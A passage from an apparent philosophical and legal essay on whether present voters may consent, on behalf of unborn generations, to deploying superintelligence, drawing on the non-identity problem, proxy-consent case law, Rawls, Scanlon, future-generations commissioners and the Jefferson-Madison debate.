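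However, the reply may imply that too many acts are wrong. If an enslaved couple cannot escape, any child they have will be a slave. The child has a right not to be enslaved, but few people would say that the parents wronged the child by having it. One answer is that the parents did not create slavery, whereas the voters would be creating the regime that shuts Nadia out. Hallie Liberto argues that the wrong lies in unfair exploitation. In the last section's example, people alive now received 60% of the benefits of building at once and suffered 10% of the damage, which looks like exploitation of those who come later. Her account applies less well to voters who made an honest mistake and gained nothing from it.

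Lukas Meyer measures harm against a threshold. On his view, a choice can harm someone by bringing her into a life below the level everyone is entitled to, even if she could never have had a better one. The threshold is hard to set. Nadia is far above it if it covers only health and income. She is below it if it includes political freedom, but then the threshold depends on the same right that Woodward needs. A threshold also doesn't help if the system makes people in 2090 twice as rich as people today but prevents a future in which others would have been ten times as rich. Parfit describes a similar version of the depletion case, in which later people are still much better off than the generation that used up the resources, and he thought no plausible theory of rights could object to it.

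In a 1999 article on wrongful life, Seana Shiffrin asked when one may harm someone who has not consented. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious patient to save her from something worse. Shiffrin thought it much harder to justify harming people merely to give them a benefit. In her example, a rich man who cannot contact his neighbours on another island drops gold bars on them from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. He keeps the gold and is better off on balance, but the injured man can still demand an apology and compensation.

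Voters who expect the system to bring wonders to later generations are like the rich man. They cannot claim to be rescuing Nadia, who does not exist in 2026 and so is in no danger. They can claim to be rescuing children alive now, who will one day fall ill, so Shiffrin's distinction supports benefits for the living more than benefits for the unborn. Its weakness is that it also counts against having children, since every life contains some pain that nobody asked for. Shiffrin accepted that becoming a parent is morally less innocent than people suppose. Someone who rejects that conclusion but still applies the distinction to the vote needs to explain why the vote is different, perhaps because parents can look after their child and the voters will be dead.

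Rahul Kumar argues in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) that wronging people depends on what they may expect of one another, not on what happens to them. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian wrongs her without hurting her, because he ignored the care that drivers owe to pedestrians, whoever she is. On Kumar's account, people can likewise owe something to whoever fills a certain role, such as being their child, and can fail that person before anyone knows who it will be. Nadia is a citizen living under institutions that earlier citizens set up, so they wronged her if they were reckless about the people who would inherit those institutions. This works less well for someone born abroad in 2090, who shares no institutions with the voters. Whether anyone was wronged also depends heavily on how carefully the country decided, so an approval that followed years of independent testing might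 wrong nobody even if it turned out badly.

### Objections that do not belong to Nadia

Other replies find something wrong with the vote without claiming that the voters wronged Nadia.

In a 2007 article, Caspar Hare defended *de dicto* concern, which is concern for whoever fits a description. A road-safety official should want the people injured in next year's accidents to be less badly hurt, even though her rules will also change who they are. In the same way, a minister might have a duty to make life go well for "the citizens of 2090", whoever they turn out to be. She would then have a reason to refuse superintelligence if refusing it would give those citizens better lives.

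Parfit had considered this idea and thought it relied on an ambiguity. He compared it to a general who always makes his the winning side, which he might do through military skill or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, a minister could make "the citizens of 2090" better off without improving anyone's life, by causing different people to be born. Hare can reply that people in certain jobs should do exactly this. Even so, Nadia cannot say that the minister failed her, since she would not have been among the better-off citizens.

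Parfit's own solution drops the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. He suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome with the lower quality of life is worse, even if the people are different. To test how much it matters whether the people are the same, he imagined two medical programmes, only one of which a country could afford. The first treats pregnant women for a condition that would leave their children with a disability. The second advises women with an untreatable condition, which always passes within two months, to wait before conceiving. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer children a year with the disability, but the first would help particular children, while the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. If he is right, voters should give Nadia's loss the same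 weight as an equal loss to a child who is alive in 2026.

The principle is harder to apply when the number of people differs between outcomes, as it surely would after a change as large as superintelligence. Suppose a no vote would lead to 8 billion people in 2090 with a quality of life of 80, on some scale, and a yes vote to 11 billion with a quality of 60. The yes vote has the higher total, 660 billion against 640 billion, although everyone in that world is worse off than everyone in the other. Ranking outcomes by their totals also implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ranking them by their averages would favour the no vote, but it implies that having a very happy child makes the world worse if everyone else is happier still.

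Parfit looked for a theory that avoided all these results and never claimed to have found it. Late in life he proposed that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet explained in enough detail how to balance such competing values. Robert Adams reviewed Parfit's book in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (1989). He strongly disagreed with the book's case for a more impersonal ethics and thought that some of its puzzles about the further future had other solutions.

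In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), David Boonin accepts the conclusion that Parfit rejects, that the choice that led to Nadia's existence was not wrong if her life is worth living, she would not otherwise exist and nobody else is harmed. He thinks people resist this because a low quality of life usually does show that somebody has made the person worse off, and they assume the same in the rare cases where it does not. But philosophers have distinguished having a low quality of life from being made worse off for forty years, and most still think depletion is wrong. Even if Boonin is right, voters in the example could ignore Nadia but would still have to justify their choice to every living child and foreigner who might be worse off.

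These replies have different implications for consent. If the objection to the vote is that it makes the world worse, as Parfit thought, then the objection is not Nadia's, and her permission could not remove it even if she could give it. Asking who may consent on her behalf makes sense only if the voters could wrong her personally, as Woodward, Meyer, Shiffrin and Kumar believe for different reasons.

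Extinction is harder for those four, because their accounts need someone who exists and has a right, a threshold, an injury or a role. The billions of people who would never be born would have no claim. Hare's official cannot improve the lives of the citizens of 2090 if there are none, and Boonin's position gives no weight to lives that never begin. Parfit's principle for equal numbers does not apply either. A theory that adds up well-being counts the missing lives, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion. A voter who rejects that conclusion can still oppose a risk of extinction because of the eight billion people it would kill, and because most of them care whether humanity continues. Those reasons are enough for most voters, but on those reasons alone, an extinction in 2026 differs from one in 2326 only in who dies, however many generations the earlier one would prevent.

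### Whether being glad to exist waives a complaint

Parfit used a letter to *The Times* to argue that the objection to teenage pregnancies cannot be that they violate the child's right to a good start in life. The letter came from a man whose mother had been 14 when he was born, and who was angry that a British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. He admitted that his early years had been hard, but said his life was now well worth living and found it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit agreed with the politician, but argued that the man could waive his right to a good start in life.

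Nadia could say the same. She enjoys her life and knows she would not exist without the vote, so perhaps she has no complaint left.

David Velleman disagreed in *Persons in Prospect* (2008), arguing that a child does not give up what his parents owed him by being glad he was born. People who are alive only because a war brought their parents together can be glad to exist and still condemn the war. Woodward mentioned the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who thought that his imprisonment in Nazi concentration camps had deepened his understanding of life, though the Nazis had still wronged him. Nadia can likewise be glad to be alive and object to who governs her.

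A person must also actually waive her right, knowing what she is giving up. Nadia could not do this until she was old enough to understand the question, and then only for herself. Parfit conceded that not everyone would react like the man who wrote to *The Times*, so an appeal to rights might still support some objection. If 10 billion people were alive in 2090 and one in a hundred refused to waive, 100 million complaints would remain. Voters in 2026 can only predict how many people would refuse, and a prediction that someone would agree is hypothetical consent, which does not bind her, just as it does not bind the owner of Dworkin's painting. A surgeon may act on such a prediction when a patient is unconscious, because she will die if he waits for her to wake.

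### Harmless acts that need permission

People who exist can be owed a say even in acts that do not harm them, because consent protects their control over their own bodies and affairs as well as their welfare. A surgeon who removes a competent woman's appendix against her will has assaulted her, even if by luck he saves her life. This is a problem for a defender of the example vote who argues that the voters do not need future people's consent if they do not harm them.

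This is much harder to apply to someone who does not yet exist. Nadia has no body or affairs in 2026 for the voters to interfere with. A rule against bringing anyone into existence without their prior consent would forbid having children. The voters therefore do not wrong Nadia merely by acting without her permission.

By 2110 Nadia is an adult, and a government that denies her any say has to justify that to her. It cannot do so by pointing to a vote held 64 years before she was born, or by reminding her that she owes it her existence. Parents who have a child in order to keep her locked up cannot justify it by saying that she would not otherwise exist. The non-identity problem may excuse the vote, but it does not excuse each later decision to keep her powerless. Drafters in 2026 cannot ask Nadia for her consent, but they can leave her able to refuse when she grows up, which the example act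 does not do.

### The right to sue in the Philippines

Courts have met the non-identity problem in "wrongful life" suits, in which a child with a serious genetic condition sues the doctors who failed to warn the parents before conception or birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have rejected these claims because negligence law requires that the doctors made the child worse off, and the child would not otherwise exist. Nadia would face the same obstacle if she sued for compensation. If she asked a court to restore her right to vote, the court would not need to compare her life with any alternative.

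A suit brought on her behalf in 2026 would be a different kind of case, but courts in the Philippines have allowed something like it. A group of Filipino children, with their parents, asked a court to cancel the government's logging licences and claimed to represent generations yet unborn. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines held that they could sue for later generations, but that their standing to do so could rest only on "the concept of intergenerational responsibility", in a passage reproduced in University College Cork's *Oposa v Factoran*. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial, but the plaintiffs did not pursue it there.

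Gatmaytan (2015), in *The end of cute*, thinks the ruling achieved nothing, despite its fame among environmental lawyers. The children had their own right to a healthy environment, so the court would have reached the same decision if they had never mentioned the unborn. Since 2010 the country's rules have allowed any citizen to sue under environmental laws on behalf of "generations yet unborn". Gatmaytan considers this equally pointless, since only living people can bring the case and naming future people does not change its outcome. He accepts that naming them would matter if a court granted a stronger remedy because the damage would last longer. An objector to superintelligence could use that argument, because a judge who counted only living plaintiffs might think a temporary order sufficient.

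Justice Marvic Leonen of the same court has a more serious worry, that suits for the unborn can "preclude future generations from making their own assessment" (Leonen, 2015, *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes*). A judgment might bind people who never chose the plaintiffs and would have argued the case differently. He raised this in a case where two people had asked the court to protect a strait from oil exploration, partly on behalf of its whales and dolphins. The court held in 2015 that the humans could sue as citizens and so had no need to speak for the animals, and Leonen agreed with the result.

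Leonen would prefer to abandon the precedent. Failing that, he would allow such suits only if they had a clear legal basis, enforced an existing right, could not conflict with the interests of anyone represented or yet to be born, and were essential to prevent an imminent catastrophe. A suit to stop superintelligence would fail the condition about conflicting interests, since some future people would want the cures, and so would almost any suit about a technology with benefits. That condition seems too strict for a case of possible extinction, because every future person with a life worth living has an interest in avoiding extinction, or would if they came to exist. Leonen's worry also applies to the campaigners' opponents, who claim to know that later generations will be grateful.

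### Duties that nobody unborn can enforce

A legal duty can exist even if the people it protects cannot sue to enforce it. In England, for example, the Attorney General can enforce a charity's duties, but people who might one day benefit from the charity usually cannot. The Filipino rule is nearly the reverse, because it lets a citizen sue without deciding what she is personally owed. Much international law on future generations creates duties and leaves others to enforce them.

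The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, which governments adopted in September 2024, defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". This definition covers Nadia but leaves out the five-year-old, whose complaint is much easier to establish. The declaration is a political commitment that does not legally bind states and gives nobody a right to sue.

In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions. But it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules, and said that this principle cannot displace those rules or go beyond their limits. Governments must take future people's interests into account when they carry out their existing duties. The court also said that whether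 individuals can bring claims over climate damage depends on particular treaties, not on the general law of state responsibility.

States, unlike the unborn, can act on the opinion. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the court regarded the duty to protect the climate as owed to the international community as a whole. A country that has suffered little damage may therefore still be able to object to another's emissions. Winzer and Adolph (2025) note in *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* that the duties also include regulating private companies. That would matter a great deal if anyone extended the reasoning to AI, because the example vote permits a private developer to act.

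No court appears to have decided a claim about AI brought on behalf of people not yet born. There is little academic groundwork for one either. For *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 law professors in English-speaking countries, partly with the risks of advanced AI in mind. The professors wanted the law to protect people living a century or more from now over three times as strongly as they thought it did. This shows support for change among legal academics, but they do not decide cases.

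A lawyer who wanted to extend the climate opinion would have to find an existing duty that a court could interpret in light of future people's interests. The environmental duties would cover a data centre's emissions, but not obviously a system that took power from the public. A better candidate is the older rule the International Court of Justice applied in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Under that rule, a government that licensed a dangerous system might have to answer to its neighbours, and a judge might read the duty more strictly if the damage would last for centuries. But other governments would bring the claim, and they might settle it for reasons unrelated to future people's interests.

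If someone challenged the example act in court the day after it passed, the best claimant would be a child living in the country. In its 2021 climate ruling, Germany's constitutional court accepted a challenge from young people on the ground that weak emissions targets would restrict their own freedom later. A child could similarly argue that the act took away a vote she had not yet been able to use, without relying on any theory about people who do not exist. Her case would also protect Nadia from much of what Nadia might object to, as long as the damage began during the child's lifetime. It would not cover damage from a system that behaved well for its first century.

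## Deciding who may consent on behalf of future people

If the voters in the example referendum claimed to have Nadia's permission, someone would have had to give it for her. Nobody can meet Nadia in 2026, whereas a lawyer who sues on behalf of a living child can meet the child, who can replace the lawyer on coming of age. Doctors and judges have developed the most detailed rules for consenting on someone else's behalf, and those rules are strictest for irreversible acts.

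### Patients who cannot decide for themselves

Courts generally use one of two tests when a patient cannot decide. Under substituted judgment, the proxy tries to make the decision the patient would have made. Under the best-interests test, the proxy chooses what would be best for the patient. Substituted judgment makes most sense for someone who used to have views of her own. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey let the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, judge whether she would have wanted doctors to turn off her ventilator. He had brought her up and knew what she was like.

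Eve, a 24-year-old Canadian, had never been able to express such views. She had an intellectual disability and a condition that made communication extremely hard. Her mother, a widow of nearly sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she herself would have to raise the child, so she asked a court for permission to consent to Eve's sterilization. One judge refused, but an appeal court authorized a hysterectomy. In *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously restored the refusal.

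Justice Gérard La Forest, who wrote the judgment, held that a court may decide for people who cannot care for themselves only for their own benefit, so relieving Eve's mother was not a reason to allow the operation. There was no evidence that Eve's health would suffer without it. A court can later change a mistaken order about where a child should live, but it could not undo this operation. La Forest added that nature or medical progress might one day at least partly free Eve from her incapacity.

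Irreversibility alone did not settle the case. La Forest accepted that a court may authorize an operation that a patient's health requires, and American courts had authorized amputations on that basis. An amputation is as permanent as a sterilization, but a patient with gangrene cannot safely delay the operation.

La Forest also refused to use substituted judgment for Eve, because he considered it a fiction to call a court's decision hers. He thought that if society wanted such sterilizations for general social purposes, the legislature should decide, subject to the constitution. Even if a legislature authorized the operation, Eve would still not have consented to it.

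The Manitoba Law Reform Commission later asked who could consent to such an operation for someone unable to decide, and summarized the Supreme Court's answer as "No one". British judges thought this too rigid. In 1987 the House of Lords allowed the sterilization of a 17-year-old girl who, the judges believed, could not understand pregnancy. Lord Hailsham argued that a court that must put a girl's welfare first cannot rule out the operation for every girl in advance. But the British judges also claimed to be acting for the girl's own good, so they would have agreed that her family's convenience could not justify the operation.

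### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg applied similar reasoning to healthy children, who will be able to decide for themselves if adults let them grow up. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), he distinguished rights to things children need at once, such as food and shelter, from "rights-in-trust", which adults must preserve until the child is old enough to use them. A baby cannot walk, but cutting off its legs violates its right to walk later. Nadia's right to vote could be a right of this kind, but unlike the baby, she does not exist when the injury happens, a difficulty the last section dealt with.

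Nobody can keep every option open for a child. Practising the violin for four hours a day leaves a girl less time for other skills, while never practising keeps her from learning to play well. In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right to an open future, and thinks the justified claims made in its name rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. His objection does little to justify the example vote. If Nadia has an interest in taking part in government, a proxy should protect it whether or not she also has a right to an open future.

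Together, the Eve ruling and Feinberg's idea suggest a rule for proxies. A proxy may permit an irreversible act only if it protects the person affected from a serious harm that would come before she could decide for herself, and should take away as few of her later choices as possible. Whoever wants the act must prove that it is needed, and someone independent must speak for the person affected. La Forest suggested both safeguards for operations on grounds of health.

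### From one patient to billions of strangers

This rule would let parents accept a risky treatment for a dying child, including one that a superintelligent system had designed. It would give the voters much less room to act for people born in 2090, who are in no danger in 2026. If humanity survives and nobody has built superintelligence, those people can decide about it when they grow up. Eve might never have been able to decide, so the reason to wait is stronger for them than for her.

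A defender of the vote could reply that humanity might not survive the wait. A superintelligent system might prevent an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise kill everyone, in which case the world would be more like the patient with gangrene. The rule allows for this, but the defender would have to show that no weaker system could prevent the catastrophe and that this one would not create a greater danger.

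Best interests are also much harder to judge for a group than for one person like Eve, because future people will want different things, and a system that cured one might leave another powerless. The law sometimes lets a proxy accept a bargain for people not yet born. Under Britain's Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a judge can approve a change to a family trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, generally only if it benefits them. Judges have accepted some risk for the unborn where a sensible adult would have taken it for herself. But the beneficiaries of a trust can lose only the money in it, and the trust deed sets out who they are and what they are due.

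Parents and guardians have a further advantage as proxies, because a relationship or a court appointment gives them their role. Some voters in 2026 will be Nadia's ancestors, but almost none will be ancestors of most people alive in 2090, and no one has appointed the voters as guardians.

Voters can still act on their own interests. Eve's mother had good reasons to want relief, but they were not reasons to think the operation was good for Eve. Similarly, a cancer patient who votes for superintelligence has a reason of her own, but she cannot present her vote as the consent of people not yet born.

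### What future people would have agreed to

If nobody can consent for future people, a defender may appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what those people would have agreed to under fair conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, their talents and the generation they belong to. He used this to work out how much each generation should save for the next. In his first version, the choosers all belong to the same generation and cannot change how much earlier generations saved, so they have no selfish reason to save. Rawls got around this problem by assuming that they cared about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he instead asked them to choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

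People choosing in this way would probably reject a ban that stayed in place no matter how safe the technology became, since they might turn out to be patients it could have cured. They would also reject the example act. Rawls gave equal political liberty priority over wealth, at least in reasonably prosperous societies, so the choosers would not trade a say in government for better medicine. He thought the purpose of saving was to establish and preserve just institutions, and a society that had them did not need to keep getting richer. A deployment that destroyed those institutions would fail his test even if it made everyone rich.

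Rawls's veil of ignorance is less useful for judging extinction. The people choosing behind it know that they exist in some generation, so none of them represents the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Parfit compared this to choosing a principle that disadvantages women when all the choosers know they are men.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles for living together that no one could reasonably reject. He compares objections one person at a time, so a million people's small gains do not add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. The objections come from the position a person is in, so nobody needs to know who will be in that position. A dying patient could object to a principle that made everyone wait a century for certainty. Someone born after the vote could object to a principle that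 let voters give away her political power for ever when they could have kept the permission revocable with little burden to themselves. Drafters could meet both objections by allowing the technology to be built on terms that a later public could change.

Scanlon's approach is contentious when an act only risks harm. Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive and otherwise gives each of them decades of extra life. Johann Frick argues in a 2015 article on social risk that people should compare their prospects before the act, and on that basis each person might have no reasonable objection. Others compare what actually happens to people, so someone who would die has a far stronger objection to the launch than someone who would live longer has to forbidding it. This second view seems to forbid the launch, but without limits it would also forbid air travel, which is certain to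 kill a few people eventually.

Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical consent on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He still thought it useful to ask what people would agree to, because the question can draw attention to a reason that matters independently. But that reason must then justify the conclusion by itself. If a developer claims that future people would have agreed to superintelligence, the useful part of the claim is that it would be good for them, which the developer must show directly. The same applies to the developer's opponents. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, an article by a Labour parliamentarian who wants a ban, presents regulation as something Britain owes its citizens "to safeguard future generations". That may well be true, but the argument has to rest on the danger of superintelligence,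 since no future generation has asked for a ban.

Jürgen Habermas proposed a narrower test in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), his book about changing the genes of embryos. He argued that parents may presume the future child's consent only when they are preventing an extreme evil that everyone could be expected to reject. They may remove a fatal disease, for example, but not add a talent. A teenager can argue with her upbringing and turn against it, but she has no such way to respond to her parents' choice of her genes. People living under a lock-in would be similarly unable to respond to the voters who created it.

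Habermas's test would let voters presume that future people consent to the prevention of childhood cancer or dementia, but not to the pursuit of greater wealth or faster travel. Voters could presume consent only to as much of the technology as the cure needed, so if a limited system could design the drugs, the drugs would not justify building a superintelligent one. Nearly everyone would also reject extinction, so voters could presume consent to precautions against it. The test therefore favours caution unless superintelligence is the only way to avoid some extreme evil.

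However, people disagree about which evils are extreme. Some deaf parents regard deafness as part of a culture and do not want doctors to remove it. With superintelligence, the dispute is over ageing, which Bostrom treats as a fatal condition awaiting surgery and others see as part of a normal life. Habermas's test gives voters a strong reason to build superintelligence if ageing counts as an extreme evil, but otherwise most of the case for hurrying on behalf of future people disappears.

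### Commissioners for future generations

Three parliaments have appointed officials to represent future generations. These officials could object but had no authority to consent on their behalf. Two of the posts did not last long in their original form.

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations and put Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, in charge. He could demand information from ministries, comment on bills in a range of areas excluding defence, and ask for time to prepare his comments. A request for time could hold up a bill that the government needed by a deadline, so ministers had a reason to negotiate with him. These negotiations make his influence hard to measure, because a bill that changed before a committee vote may have changed for other reasons. Some members of the Knesset thought he had too much power to interfere in their work. The Knesset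 did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the post in 2010.

Hungary's parliament chose an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate citizens' complaints, call on polluters to stop, join court cases and comment on bills. His office intervened against a straw-burning power plant planned near the Tokaj vineyards, and the plant never opened. At the start of 2012, under a new constitution, the government merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy there, with a smaller staff and less power to act independently.

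The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer and has weaker powers. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations, which those bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against the advice of a planning inspector. Howe's opposition may have helped, but Drakeford said the cost alone was reason enough. In the same year a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act against the closure of a school, because she saw its duties as general aims that individuals could not enforce.

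These cases suggest that a legislature is more likely to tolerate a representative who cannot obstruct it, though three offices are too few to prove much. Advice may still be useful. In an experiment with 180 participants, Klaser found that institutions could steer people towards sustainable choices through advice alone, whereas earlier studies had suggested that they needed powers of enforcement. But the participants did not have to consider shareholders or elections. Parliament could have passed the example act even if a Welsh-style commissioner had published a critical review of it.

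### Speaking for an imagined generation

Researchers in Japan have tried a cheaper alternative to a permanent office, called Future Design, in which some participants in a discussion speak as if they belonged to a later generation. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others have developed the method since the early 2010s. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports the first laboratory test, with students at Kochi University of Technology.

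Each "generation" was a group of three students, and five generations chose in turn. The first could share 3,600 yen by choosing option A or 2,700 yen by choosing option B. Choosing A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next generation, while B left them unchanged. If every generation chose B, each would get 2,700 yen, but if they all chose A, the fifth would get nothing. Each generation had ten minutes to agree.

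In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. Groups with such a proxy chose B in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) for groups without one. A proxy mattered most where some members cared mainly about themselves. Among groups with at least one member whom a questionnaire classed as not "prosocial", 13 of the 21 with a proxy chose B, while none of the nine without one did.

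The evidence is weaker than those percentages make it look. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had decided, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Among the first groups in each chain, which had no predecessors to copy, five of the seven with a proxy chose B, compared with one of the five without. The difference is in the same direction, but twelve groups are too few to settle the matter. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have tried to please the professors who gave the instructions, and that participants could see the next group in the waiting room, whereas people making real decisions cannot see the future generations they affect.

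Later studies have had mixed results. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reports that when the same experiment was run in Dhaka, Bangladesh, about 30% of groups chose B with or without a proxy. The researchers then had all three members choose first as if they belonged to the next generation and again as members of their own, with a majority vote to settle any difference between the two choices. The share choosing B rose above 80%. In an experiment in Nepal, recording groups' reasons and passing them on to later generations raised the share choosing the sustainable option from 64% to 85%. Japanese towns have also used the method, starting with Yahaba in 2015. Saijo both advocates and reviews the method, so independent tests would be valuable.

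Surveys outside this game have produced mixed results. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, analysed 950 responses from people in Taiwan and found that imagining life in a future generation raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%. They also mention an earlier study in which the exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. Yet Qin, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Does future framing affect people's contribution to climate change mitigation*, tested three exercises on about 1,000 people online, including writing a letter to a child living in 2060, and each raised donations by 18% to 20%. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future. The letters increased parents' concern for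 future generations but had no detectable effect on donations or support for climate policies, even when the letter seemed to come from the parent's own future child.

The exercise can therefore make people feel more for their successors without changing what they do. The imagined successors may also want different things from the real ones. In the Japanese game, everybody knew that later groups would prefer more money. But a participant speaking for the people of 2090 in a debate about superintelligence would have to guess whether they would mind losing political control more than waiting longer for a cure, and she might simply assume they share her opinion.

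### Proxies with a stake in the decision

Anyone alive in 2026 who spoke for future people would have something to gain or lose. Older voters might hope for a cure, translators might fear for their jobs, and shareholders in the developer could become very rich. Negotiators seem to favour themselves when they are not told to consider later generations. Reinke (2023) describes research by psychologists in Lüneburg and Hildesheim which found that negotiators secured their own interests at future generations' expense.

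Appointing a proxy reduces this problem but does not remove it. The proxies in the Kochi experiment received a share of the money their own group took. Of the 33 whose final opinions the researchers could identify, 10 supported option A, which went against the interests of the people they were supposed to represent.

Even a small personal gain could distort a proxy's decision about superintelligence. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, a proxy who served the living by choosing to build at once would gain 2 for them and lose 54 for the future people she represented.

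A proxy's good intentions are not a sufficient safeguard. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilized, without appointing anyone to speak for the girl. The mother may have sincerely believed that she was protecting her daughter. The family told the girl that surgeons were removing her appendix, and she learned the truth only after she had married and tried to have children.

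Parliament could follow La Forest's advice and appoint an independent representative for future people before the example referendum. The representative could not hold shares in the developer or work for it afterwards. Since future people would disagree, Parliament might appoint two representatives, one to press their interest in early cures and the other their interest in keeping control. Courts sometimes appoint separate lawyers for siblings whose interests conflict.

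Neither representative should have the power to consent for future people. A power to delay is easier to justify, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken approval. Because delay also harms people, the power would need a limit and a purpose, such as letting independent scientists finish testing the system. Parliament would also have to protect the representatives from dismissal, or the government could leave the post empty, as the Knesset did.

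## Deciding how far one generation's vote can bind the next

If nobody can consent for future people, a defender of the example vote has to argue that it has authority over them without their consent, just as a parliament claims authority over citizens who voted for the losing side. Old laws depend on the same kind of authority, since they apply to people who had no part in passing them. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison debated whether such authority is legitimate, and their letters are still a good place to start.

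### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use someone else's property and enjoy its produce without using it up. He argued that nobody can oblige the next occupants of his land to pay his debts, because he could then spend several generations' income in his own lifetime. He thought a society's rights were only the sum of its members' rights, so a whole generation could not bind the next to its debts either. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that the idea was already commonplace, but Jefferson went on to calculate a time limit.

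Jefferson began with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could borrow for 34 years when they came of age, but for only one year at 54. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a table of 23,994 deaths published by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of the adults alive on any day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded up to 19 years. Because the number of adults stays constant, adults who had been too young to take part in a decision would then begin to outnumber the surviving adults who could.

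Jefferson concluded that no nation could validly borrow for longer than 19 years, and that every constitution and law "naturally expires" after the same period. Enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from bankers in Genoa, spending the money on food and drink, and agreeing that interest would start only after 19 years and then continue for ever. He thought the next generation would owe the bankers nothing.

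People live longer now. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 83 and all died at 83, half of them would be dead after about 33 years. By that rough estimate, a vote held in 2026 would lose its authority around 2059, three decades before Nadia's birth.

Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He denied that this was as good as having laws expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way of repeal. A law that expires needs a new majority to survive, whereas opponents of a permanent law have to assemble a majority against whoever profits from it, such as the developer in the example vote, who would by then be very rich.

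### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that a constitution that needed regular renewal would lose the respect that comes with age, and that a country might be left without a government if nobody renewed its constitution in time. He added that if ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as each deadline approached.

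He also argued that the living inherit the improvements made by the dead as well as the earth itself. These improvements "form a charge against the living", who must satisfy it by carrying out the wishes that came with them. Debts that paid for repelling a conquest benefit the unborn too, so the unborn may fairly help to repay them. But the burdens the dead leave must not exceed the benefits. In the invented example used earlier to show the value of waiting, building at once fails this test because it gives future people an expected loss of 22, while waiting for full information passes because it gives them an expected gain of 32.

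Madison was thinking of money and property, though, and it is hard to say what gift would make up for the loss of self-government. In the Federalist Society video *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman applies the argument to the American Constitution, which he treats as an improvement whose beneficiaries owe something in return. His version is more persuasive because Americans can still amend the Constitution.

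Madison also argued from tacit assent, which he inferred wherever people did not openly dissent. He thought that without it even majority rule would collapse, because each new adult could say that she had never agreed to let majorities bind her. Hume's sleeping passenger, who cannot easily leave the ship, is a problem for this argument. An irreversible technology weakens it further, because people's silence about a law or system can be evidence that they accept it only if they could remove it.

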